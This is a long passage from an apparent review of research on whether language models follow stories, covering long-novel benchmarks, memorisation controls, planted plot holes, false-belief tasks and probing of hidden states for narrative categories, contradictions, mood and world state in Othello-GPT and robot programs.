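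The model receives the entire book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 55.8 percent. Readers of the same books judged 97.4 percent of single claims correctly, which would mean about 95 percent of pairs if their mistakes were independent.

Every open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored below chance, and one scored just 3.9 percent. A model can score below chance on pairs without doing worse than guessing on single claims, because a model that answers "true" every time gets half the claims right but fails every pair.

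The models did worse when the evidence was spread out, averaging 59.8 percent on pairs that a reader could settle from a sentence or two and 41.6 percent on pairs that required reasoning across the whole book. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 40.2 percent overall, although a version of the same model had scored 89.6 percent on tests of finding planted sentences in long texts. Finding a sentence is evidently much easier for these models than working out what it implies much later in a book.

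In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to world state. They gave seven models 40 novels and asked for a summary, each character's last known location, and how much time passes in the story. They had no human answer key, so they compared each model's answers about the whole novel with its answers about the separate chapters.

On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's summaries scored about 0.8 at every length. Its character locations scored 0.17 for the shortest novels and 0.09 for the longest, and most other models scored close to zero on the longest. These figures measure consistency, so a low score could mean the answers about the chapters were wrong. Human readers may not do well on character locations either, since they don't routinely follow spatial layout.

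The researchers also tested the models with only the title and author, a control that the Story Cloze Test lacked. The models' summary scores fell by about a third and their location scores fell nearly to zero, but their estimates of elapsed time scored as well as before. Those estimates are therefore poor evidence that the models had followed time in the novels.

More recent results are mixed. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on complete novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English and found that most struggled, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an exception. Even strong models lose accuracy as questions require more linked steps. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), the best fell below 80 percent on four-step questions about 128,000-token passages. *LongNovel* (2026) found models weak at spotting false statements in summaries of novels, but it tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters,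 which are far from the strongest available.

*CLIPPER* (2025) trained open models to judge easier claims, which other models had written from outlines of books. The trained models improved on NoCha but still fell well short of OpenAI's o1, probably because human readers wrote NoCha's claims and included details that an outline omits.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of question. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) describes a system that builds an external record of a long story and retrieves from it. The system correctly answered 87 percent of questions about characters, 64 percent about causes and motives, 53 percent about time and 50 percent about how the narrative progresses. This is consistent with event order and plot being harder than simple facts, although the questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

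### Answering without the book

Another problem is that a model may know a famous novel's plot from training. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the public part of NoCha, which covers classics. The model judged about 80 percent of single claims correctly without being given any of the books, and did slightly worse with retrieved passages.

Their own test, PRELUDE, uses 795 short, invented episodes from characters' earlier lives, all generated by language models. People who knew the books well judged whether each episode was consistent with the novel. One gives Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, a secret study of Indian medicine that made him an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it because he never shows any such expertise in the novel, which no single passage could establish.

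The table gives accuracy in percent. The Story Cloze row compares two different systems, and the other rows compare a model with itself.

| Test | Chance | Without the text | With the text | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, classifier and language model | 50 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 100 |
| NoCha classics, GPT-4o | 50 | 80.2 | 73.8 | 97 |
| PRELUDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 82 |

In the NoCha and PRELUDE rows, "with the text" means with retrieved passages. For PRELUDE these came to about 20,000 tokens, a small part of a typical novel, and some weaker models improved with them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading makes models worse, but it does show that a good score on a well-known book is weak evidence that a model has followed the text it was given.

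### Planted plot holes

Another approach is to damage a story and see whether the model notices. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a continuity error formally. Let F be the set of statements that are true in story f. A statement φ is an error if:

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⇒ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

In other words, the rest of the story implies that φ is false. The definition doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements is the mistake. If one sentence puts the letter in the coat and another puts it in the desk at the same moment, each may count as an error given the other.

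Ahuja and colleagues make a flawed story by dividing a tale into three acts and picking a moderately important fact from the first. They have a language model rewrite the whole tale as if that fact were false, then join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In a longer version of Ana's story, for example, Ben might take the letter in the first act but, according to the ending, never have touched it. At least three people checked each proposed error, and about 70 percent of the errors passed.

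The main set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words. Leading models of early 2025 did poorly on it, and more reasoning didn't help OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and sometimes made them worse. On a set of fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, still much shorter than a novel, almost all models were close to chance at detecting whether a story contained an error.

As with the Story Cloze Test, a weakness of this design is that a system could in principle succeed by detecting differences in style, because a model wrote parts of every flawed story and humans wrote all of the intact ones. Ahuja and colleagues partly guard against this with a stricter task, in which the system must identify a sentence containing the error and a sentence that it contradicts. Style might reveal the rewritten sentence, but it would not help much with finding the one it contradicts.

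### Deaths in retold myths

Fan fiction about Greek myths often changes the plot, so it can test whether a model's answers come from the text or from the original myth. For *Llamas Don't Understand Fiction*, Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues (2025) collected 59 such stories containing 246 deaths. They asked two open models with 70 billion parameters, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek, to list the victim, killer and manner of each death.

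At best, a model got a quarter of the deaths entirely right. Most mistakes were omissions. Given the full stories, the models correctly extracted about a quarter of the deaths the narrator reported, but at most 5 percent of those a character reported in direct speech. They also did worse on longer stories.

In one case, Meta's model summarised a story with Clytemnestra, Agamemnon and Cassandra, and added that Clytemnestra wanted revenge for the death of her daughter Iphigenia. It then used this summary to list Iphigenia as a victim whom Agamemnon had stabbed. Iphigenia's death is in the myth but not in the story. This kind of error is more informative than an omission because it shows where the answer came from. A larger set of stories with deliberately changed deaths would show how often it happens.

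### Small changes to false-belief stories

Ana's search for the letter has the same structure as a classic psychological test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child or model being tested has to say where Sally will look. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) write in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that language models now solve such tasks, but that stories of this type are common in training data, so a model could have learned the standard version.

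Earlier experiments gave good reason for that suspicion. Ullman (2023) made small changes to standard false-belief stories, for example by making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see inside. The model he tested still answered as if the character believed the label. Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories by varying who enters, leaves, talks and moves objects. On the hardest of these stories, GPT-4o scored 9 percent and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored zero.

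Sclar and colleagues searched for stories that would defeat the models. Those two scores therefore show that failures were easy to find, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on an ordinary story about a mistaken character. Both models also date from 2024 and are no longer close to the state of the art.

Fragility may not distinguish models from people either. Sahin and colleagues note that adults also fail some altered versions of the task. They conclude that answers alone cannot show how a model solves it, so they examine the model's attention heads.

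### The stories that models write

A model that writes its own story chooses the events and can avoid anything it can't keep track of, so its mistakes are quite informative. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that current models still contradict themselves in long stories, especially about facts and time, and that these errors cluster in predictable parts of the narrative. But its checking method counts every contradiction as an error, including any intended as a surprise.

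Ahuja and colleagues ran their best plot-hole detector on model-written versions of existing stories. Compared with the human originals, it flagged errors over 50 percent more often in summaries and over twice as often in modern adaptations. Since the detector is a language model with limited accuracy, the comparison is more useful than the absolute rates. A summary can also create an apparent hole by leaving out the sentence that explains an event.

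Models' plots also tend to resemble one another. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian et al., 2024) compared the arcs and turning points of human- and model-written stories. The models' stories were uniformly positive, lacked tension, and varied less than the human ones.

This sameness doesn't show that the models lack a grasp of structure, because a formula that stays the same when the characters, setting and wording change is itself a kind of structure. Human storytellers repeat themselves too, even though they can follow a plot. *The Tatort Test of Intelligence* (Kramer, Baur and Reinhardt, 2026) notes that literary theorists built on Vladimir Propp's study of folktales to describe recurring roles such as villain, helper and false hero.

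Sameness in stories by models is better evidence of what the models write by default than of what they can write. Tian and colleagues found that models wrote more varied and suspenseful stories when given explicit information about features such as turning points, which suggests that at least some of the sameness comes from these defaults. Training on human ratings may contribute to the defaults, since people may rate stories with cheerful endings more highly.

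Still, the coherence of model-written stories is less impressive when their plots repeat, because a model can write a stock scene from a schema alone. A schema can't supply facts that belong to only one story, and *Lost in Stories* found that models get facts wrong, among other errors. This is consistent with a model having stronger schemas than its record of the particular story, although human novelists also make continuity errors.

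### What the answers leave open

Testing models on newly published books only temporarily prevents them from answering from memory. The novels in NoCha were new in 2024, but later models may have trained on them or on reviews that give away the plot. A rising score can then mean better reading, better memory or both. Newly written stories help only if their plots are also new, because a new story about a stock situation still tests memory of that situation.

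Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help. On 100 examples from PRELUDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer 68.7 percent of the time, but in its most accurate run people found both the answer and the reasoning correct in only 43 percent of cases. For human readers, the figures were 82 and 79 percent. The gap suggests that many of the model's right answers were lucky or came from a shortcut. But a model's explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a model could explain an answer badly and still have a good internal record of the story.

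Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model may hold information it doesn't report. Some deaths in the fan fiction appear only in dialogue, and both models missed several of these when working from the full story. When Graciotti and colleagues first asked for a summary focused on deaths, the models stated some of the missed deaths plainly and then extracted them, so the information had been available to them all along. De Langis and colleagues found a similar gap between the contradictions a probe could detect inside models and the ratings the models gave.

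Models can also differ from people in what they report about a story. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared 5,550 summaries of 150 novels and found that models and people differed systematically in which parts of the books they drew on. Kramer and colleagues asked people and a language model to name the suspects at regular points in four German radio crime plays. The model usually named many more than people did. It may have been worse at predicting where the plot was going, or it may have named suspects on less evidence.

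Even a perfect score on new stories, with every known shortcut removed, would not show whether a model tracked the letter's location as it read or worked it out from the earlier text only when asked.

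## Reading narrative categories, coherence and mood from hidden states

Researchers can study what a model represents as it processes text by examining its hidden states before anyone asks it a question. They usually use a linear probe, the simplest kind of probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the method in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and consider it good for suggesting hypotheses about a model but not for confirming them.

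### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether hidden states distinguish time expressions from other words. A linear probe computes a probability from the hidden state at each word:

P(time | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds the results and the constant, and converts the total to a probability. If a state held two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5 with a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability about 82 percent. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce the probe's errors on hand-labelled words.

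Because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state, a good score means the property is fairly easy to read from that state. A more complex probe might work out the property from other information in the hidden state, or even from noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes where possible. A poor score is harder to interpret, since the property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

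### Why a high score can mislead

Even a linear probe can learn the task from its labels. Given enough examples, it can learn word by word that "yesterday" is a time expression and "coat" is not. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called the control task. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label for every occurrence of the word. In a control version of our task, a coin flip might make every "coat" a time expression and every "yesterday" something else. Neither meaning nor grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. The comparison gives the probe's selectivity:

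selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95 percent on the real task and 90 percent on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success may come from memorisation. If it scores 60 percent on the control, its selectivity is 35 points, and it must be relying on some regularity in the states.

That regularity may still be shallow. A probe might detect only part of speech. If most adverbs in the text are time expressions, it will do well on the real task and badly on the control, where the coin flips break the link between adverbs and time. Its selectivity will be high even though it has found only grammar. Researchers therefore also need a text baseline, a second classifier that receives the words or their parts of speech but no hidden states. If the probe does no better than this classifier, its score is not evidence of anything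 beyond wording.

Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, is a simple version of Harding's test for Use. It removes the probe's direction from the state:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

After the erasure, the weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives every text the same score. If the model's output gets worse, the model probably used the erased information, unless the erasure also damaged something else. If the output stays the same, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had another copy.

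### Narrative categories in *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei and colleagues applied a linear probe to the first five chapters of Austen's novel. ChatGPT labelled 5,088 tokens as character, time, space, causality or "others", and the researchers checked every label. Most tokens were single words, but some were phrases such as "in front of". The hidden states came from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 Google model that uses the words on both sides of each token. After training on 3,561 tokens, the probe labelled 94 percent of the remaining 1,527 correctly.

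As a control, Bei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random vectors, and it scored 47 percent. This comparison makes 94 percent look better than it is, because 70.1 percent of the tokens belong to "others", and a program that gave every token that label would score 70 percent. The control scored lower because Bei and colleagues weighted the rare categories heavily to stop the probe from ignoring them. In training, an error on a causality token counted about 150 times as much as an error on an "others" token, which made always answering "others" a poor strategy.

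Bei and colleagues leave a parts-of-speech-only baseline to future work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79 percent of the character tokens, and character tokens make up 23.1 percent of the data. A rule that labels every pronoun and proper noun "character" and everything else "others" could therefore score up to about 88 percent, minus its errors on non-character words such as "it" and "Netherfield". Part of the link between part of speech and category comes from the labelling instructions, which defined the categories largely by grammatical function.

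The random-vector control does not rule out word identity as an explanation either. Each token received its own random vector, so two occurrences of "therefore" had unrelated vectors, and the control probe could not use what it had learned about a word in training. BERT's states for the two occurrences are likely to be similar, if only because the word is the same. The comparison shows that BERT's states contain some information about the categories, but much of that information could be the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang's control keeps the real states and randomises the labels instead. Another option would be to give each distinct word a single random vector, which would show how well a probe can do from word identity alone.

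The result for causality rests on very little data. Only 25 tokens have that label, and they come from just seven words: "for" (11 times), "therefore" (6), "because" (3), "since" (2), and "consequently", "thereby" and "so" (once each). Eight of the 25 are in the test set. The probe found six of those eight, a recall of 0.75, but it also applied the label to six tokens that did not have it, so its precision was 0.50. One more miss would have lowered the recall to 0.63, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the recall runs from about 0.35 to 0.97.

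Words such as "therefore" and "because" nearly always signal a cause or consequence, so the probe only has to recognise them. "For" is a better test because it is often an ordinary preposition, but its labels are inconsistent. Bei and colleagues point out that "for" is labelled as causality in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" and as "others" in "What a fine thing for our girls".

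Even a perfect score would only show that BERT's states distinguish causal connectives from other words. In the letter story, Ana won't find the letter because Ben has moved it, but the text has no connective marking this causal link.

### Contradictions in matched stories

The contradiction paradigm, which the psychologists Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien used in 1993, controls for word identity much better. Each reader sees one of two versions of a story that differ only in an early passage. In the coherent version of the story about Mary, she is not a vegetarian and never worries about her diet. Both versions later include the same sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger. Albrecht and O'Brien found that people detect the contradiction immediately, even when the sentence fits well with the ones just before it.

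De Langis and colleagues took 18 such pairs from a 2024 reading study and wrote seven more with the help of Claude and feedback from psychologists. They gave the 25 pairs to six open models, and first measured the perplexity of the critical sentence:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ))

The sum runs over the n tokens of the sentence. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. All six models had a higher average perplexity when the sentence contradicted the earlier passage, so the passage affected their predictions in the right direction.

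They then trained linear probes to tell the two versions apart, using the hidden state at the last token of either the critical sentence or the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt. The table gives probe accuracy in percent, where chance is 50, and the mean ratings. The last two columns compare the difference between those means with the difference the paper reports.

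| Model | Probe at conflict | Probe at end | Rating, coherent | Rating, contradictory | Difference of means | Printed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
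| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The printed differences do not match the means, especially for the two Llama-3.1 models. Most models rated the two versions similarly by either set of figures. De Langis and colleagues describe the smaller models' probes at the end of the story as near chance, at roughly 50 to 60 percent, but the figures in their table are slightly higher.

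The probe results at the conflict are fairly convincing. The critical sentence is identical in both versions, so the probe can't distinguish them by that sentence's wording. Both versions of each story were kept together in either the training or the test data, so the probe had to generalise to new stories. The main gap is the lack of a text-only baseline for the earlier passages. Attention can carry information about words such as "strict" into later states, and if the contradictory versions tend to describe characters in stronger terms, a probe could detect that instead of the contradiction.

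The contrast between good probes and poor ratings is less clear. Researchers point the probe at the right sentence and train it on labelled examples, whereas the model has to find the problem and report it after the story has ended. The mean ratings may also understate the models' ability. De Langis and colleagues also report how accurately the models' coherence responses distinguish the two versions. Four of the six models reach 71 to 77 percent, including Qwen2.5 7B, whose mean ratings for the two versions were almost identical.

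### Does the model lose track of the contradiction?

De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may represent the contradiction briefly and then lose access to it, which would explain the weaker probes at the end of the story and the weak ratings. They conclude that the models lack a robust process for monitoring coherence. In support, they note that Llama-3.1 70B had both the best probe at the end and the clearest ratings.

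The paper also mentions that the information may stay at the critical sentence and remain available through attention, which seems at least as likely. A transformer keeps the states of all earlier tokens while it processes later ones, so it doesn't need to copy everything into the newest state. There is little reason for the state at the last full stop of Mary's story to record that she ordered the wrong meal. If someone then asks whether the story makes sense, an attention head can retrieve that fact from the earlier state, but a probe at the full stop would miss it.

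The pattern across models gives little support to the first explanation. Qwen2.5 72B ties with Llama-3.1 70B on the probe at the end, yet its ratings differ by only 0.68 points. Qwen3 8B has one of the worst probe results at the end but the second-clearest ratings. A better test would block attention from the answer to the critical sentence and check whether the rating changes. If it does, the model was still using the earlier state.

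### Contradictory or only surprising

A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is surprising as well as contradictory, and the probe may detect only the surprise. To separate the two, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories, in which an added passage resolves the contradiction. In Mary's story, her friend Joan overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. Mary's order is then consistent with the story, although the text still mentions vegetarianism.

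New probes separated contradictory stories from ordinary coherent ones with 80 to 92 percent accuracy, but their accuracy was only 41 to 64 percent when separating contradictory stories from explained ones. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may rely on learned expectations about stories instead of a situation model.

The third comparison makes this account harder to accept. If the states recorded surprise, and the explained stories were still surprising, a probe should have separated them from the ordinary coherent stories, but it scored between 43 and 54 percent, which is chance. The same result counts against the idea that the probe detects only an earlier mention of vegetarianism. Perhaps the explanation works in some stories and not in others, so the explained stories fall between the other two groups. With so few stories, noise is also a serious possibility.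 Human readers are an imperfect standard too, since earlier studies found that an explanation reduces their difficulty without eliminating it.

### Deserts and vegetarians

Models were more sensitive to events that clash with the setting, such as rain in a desert, than to characters acting against an established trait, such as a vegetarian having a cheeseburger. Probes were generally more accurate for the setting conflicts, and the perplexity gap between the two versions in each pair was larger. The comparison used ten setting pairs and fifteen trait pairs.

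The perplexity evidence for a difference between setting and trait conflicts is weaker than it looks. An earlier version of de Langis and colleagues' paper gives average perplexities by conflict type for the 18 original pairs. In Llama-3.1 70B, a setting conflict raised perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3, and a trait conflict raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The first increase is about three times as large in absolute terms, but both roughly double the starting value. The ratio is the more natural comparison because perplexity is calculated by multiplying token probabilities. Across the six models, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 for setting conflicts and 1.5 to 2.2 for trait conflicts, so the two types hardly differ by this measure.

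The comparison with people is weak for a different reason, because the model figures measure how much a contradiction changed the result, while the human figures are overall reading times. Readers took an average of 1,968 milliseconds over the critical sentence in the setting stories and 1,914 in the trait stories, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues had too little data to test whether contradictions slowed people more in one type of story than the other. People may therefore show the same difference between story types as the models, if there is one.

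### Possible and impossible events

Setting conflicts depend partly on which events are plausible in general. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in hidden states, using single sentences about events in four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the words don't describe an event.

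They did not train a classifier by trial and error. Instead, they took pairs of sentences that differed in category, subtracted one hidden state from the other at the final full stop, and averaged the results:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

The vector v is a direction from one category toward the other. For each new pair of sentences, the method computes h · v for both and checks whether the right one scores higher. The method has little capacity to memorise individual examples, so there is less need for a control task.

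Their other controls are stronger than those in the study of *Pride and Prejudice*. They compared the directions with random vectors, with the directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary text, and with the probability the model gave each sentence. They also tested the directions on three datasets from other studies. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, but results for smaller models were mixed.

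Two of the datasets contain sentence pairs designed to rule out shortcuts. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" use the same words, so word identity can't separate them. In the other dataset, the nonsensical sentence contains the word more closely related to the context. For example, a microscope has more to do with scientific research than a traveller does, but only the traveller could fund it. Sentence probability systematically gave the wrong answer on these pairs, while the new directions reliably separated sensible from nonsensical sentences in both datasets.

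The directions also predicted human judgements of whether an event was possible. The table gives the share of people who judged that someone could stay awake for a given time, alongside predictions based on Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Staying awake for | People | From the directions | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

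Evidence that the models use these directions is preliminary. Lepori and colleagues added them to the hidden states of two small models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. When they added the "impossible" direction, one model continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "new song". Other completions were less successful, including a wound treated "using a French". The completions became less probable in the expected order, from the "improbable" direction to the "inconceivable" one. But the study compared steering only with no steering, so it's unclear how much of this a random vector of the same size would have produced.

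A direction for general plausibility could help a model detect that rain in a desert is unlikely. It would help little with Mary, since people often order cheeseburgers, and it could cause errors on a fairy tale in which laptops buy teachers. To show that a model represents what is possible in a particular story, researchers would have to find hidden states that track what the story's own rules allow when those rules conflict with ordinary experience.

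### Who did what to whom

To represent a sequence of events, a model must first distinguish who acted from who was acted on in each event. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with events in which the participants could plausibly swap roles. For example, a lawyer and an author could each save the other, so plausibility gives no clue to who saved whom. Earlier probing studies had found information about these roles, but mostly in natural text, where such clues are common.

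The first experiment compared the hidden states for 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with the states for altered versions. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in a different form, and "The author saved the lawyer" reverses the event but keeps the form. In all four models tested, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was. People rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original.

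This shows that grammatical form has more influence on the states as a whole than who did what. Information about roles could still occupy a small part of the state, so the second experiment used linear classifiers to look for it. The sentences described giving in 12 different structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The classifier received the difference between two sentences' states and had to decide whether the giver and receiver were the same in both. It was trained on ten structures and tested on the other two, so it couldn't succeed with a rule that worked for only some structures, such as looking for "by".

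Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent. The best layer, in the small model GPT-2, averaged about 63 percent but ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures Denning and colleagues held out.

The form of the question may have lowered these scores. Suppose the states had a direction on which sentences score +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Two sentences with the same giver would differ by 0, and two with different givers by +2 or −2, depending on their order. A linear classifier applies a single cut-off to a weighted sum, so it can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2. A probe trained to identify the giver in a single sentence would avoid this problem.

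Denning and colleagues had more success with attention heads. They measured how strongly each head in BERT linked the main words of a sentence, and trained the same kind of classifier on these attention weights. The best of the 144 heads reached 79 percent on the held-out structures. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most of the structures. This classifier also had to judge whether two sentences matched, so that task can't fully explain the poor results with hidden states.

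The result supports the point about Mary's cheeseburger, that information can be available in a model without appearing in the state at the end of a sentence. Here it appears in how BERT moves information between words. However, Denning and colleagues did not intervene on the head, so their result doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on it. All four models are also old and small, with at most eight billion parameters.

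### Mood from sentence to sentence

The mood of a story changes as it goes on, so it suits probes that follow a text over time. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, studied this using Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and short computer-generated stories. In one story, a boy called Samuel finds a lantern, falls into a hole, discovers frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them.

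After each sentence, they asked the model how happy the story was on a scale from 0 to 10, and likewise for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged over the model's possible answers and divided by ten:

y = (1/10) Σ i · p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gives to answer i. If it gives 60 percent to 7 and 40 percent to 8, then y is 0.74. For Samuel's story, happiness drops when he falls, sadness rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse at the end.

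They also ran the model on each story with no questions and saved its hidden state at the end of each sentence. They trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings from these states, and tested them on 500 others. The typical error was 0.09, or just under one point on the ten-point scale. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a blog post about the study, calls the probes "very accurate" and treats their accuracy as a reason to trust that the ratings reflect what the model believes.

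The evidence for that is fairly limited. The model computes its ratings from the same text, so any feature of the text that affects the ratings could also help the probe. Words such as "scared", "trapped" and "cheered" probably explain much of the probe's accuracy, but Bigelow and colleagues have no text-only baseline to measure how much. They also don't report the error of a probe that always guesses the average rating, which could be small for an emotion such as disgust if most stories contain little of it. They found that the states also encode how far the story has progressed, which could help predict mood if many stories end happily.

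The paper did include one useful control, a set of six loosely related concepts such as animals and magic. The probes predicted ratings for these almost as well as for emotions, with an error of 0.11, so accurate probes are not specific to emotion. Emotions that tended to be close together in the ratings were also close together in the hidden states, and this agreement was weaker for the loosely related concepts. The arrangement of the emotions resembled one from a 1977 study of human judgements, with a correlation of 0.93, though six emotions give only 15 distances to compare.

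Bigelow and colleagues also tested whether the states affect the ratings. Adding the probe's direction at one layer did not change the final rating, because the effect disappeared within a few layers. Adding it across seven layers did change it, as did adding a difference between average states at a single layer. So a direction that predicts the ratings well is not necessarily a good one for changing them.

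The successful interventions also affected emotions they didn't target. Pushing the model toward sadness, for example, raised its ratings for anger, and these effects tended to be larger between emotions that were close together. The interventions are better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the model uses the information. But they were tested on the model's answers to a question about emotion, so they don't show whether the same states influence what happens next when the model writes a story.

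The ratings also apply to the story as a whole. If Ana is upset about the letter and Ben is pleased to have it, a single happiness score can't show which of them is happy.

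## Reading the state of a described world from hidden states

The state of a described world is easier to test for than a story's sadness, because a simple program can work out where everything is after each event. Bigelow and colleagues had no exact answer for how sad Samuel's story is after its fourth sentence, so they had to check their probes against the model's own ratings. The cleanest tests of world state use small models trained from scratch on records of a simple world, since such models can't have learned anything from photographs, human feedback or other texts.

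### A board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed, but later moves may have changed its colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in a version trained on 20 million random legal games, and 5.17 percent of the time in a version trained on roughly 110,000 championship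 games.

Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another version without any games that start with one particular opening move, and it still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained model. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares for the model trained on random games, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained model.

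*Emergent World Representations* concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe works on the same model if it is trained to classify discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property, so any poor probe score should be interpreted cautiously.

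To find out whether the model uses its record of the board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose a square holds a white disc. They adjusted the hidden state h in small steps until the probe reported a black one:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the board they wanted, ∂L/∂h shows how each number in the hidden state affects L, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the model upward, because later layers would otherwise use unedited information.

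If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they counted the illegal moves among the model's ten most probable and the legal moves missing from them. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned from examples which moves are legal on an unreachable board, so it must have computed them from the edited board.

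This is good evidence for both Information and Use in Harding's sense. It is less clear whether the model has one coherent set of rules for the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented, and warns that probes can make such models look sounder than they are.

### Programs with swapped meanings

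The first successful probe on Othello-GPT was a neural network, so it might have learned enough of the rules to work out the board from a record of the moves alone. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) introduces a control for this problem.

The programs in Jin and Rinard's study steer a robot around a grid using five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text contained five starting grids, the five grids that result, and the program that turns the first set into the second, but none of the grids in between. After training on 500,000 such texts, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new tasks. As the model wrote each command, they probed its hidden state for which way the robot was facing, where it was relative to its start, and whether it faced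 an obstacle.

They then changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five commands change, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another. If they contain the robot's state under the original meanings, the new meanings should be harder to learn.

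The table gives the probes' scores in percent, averaged over the three properties.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

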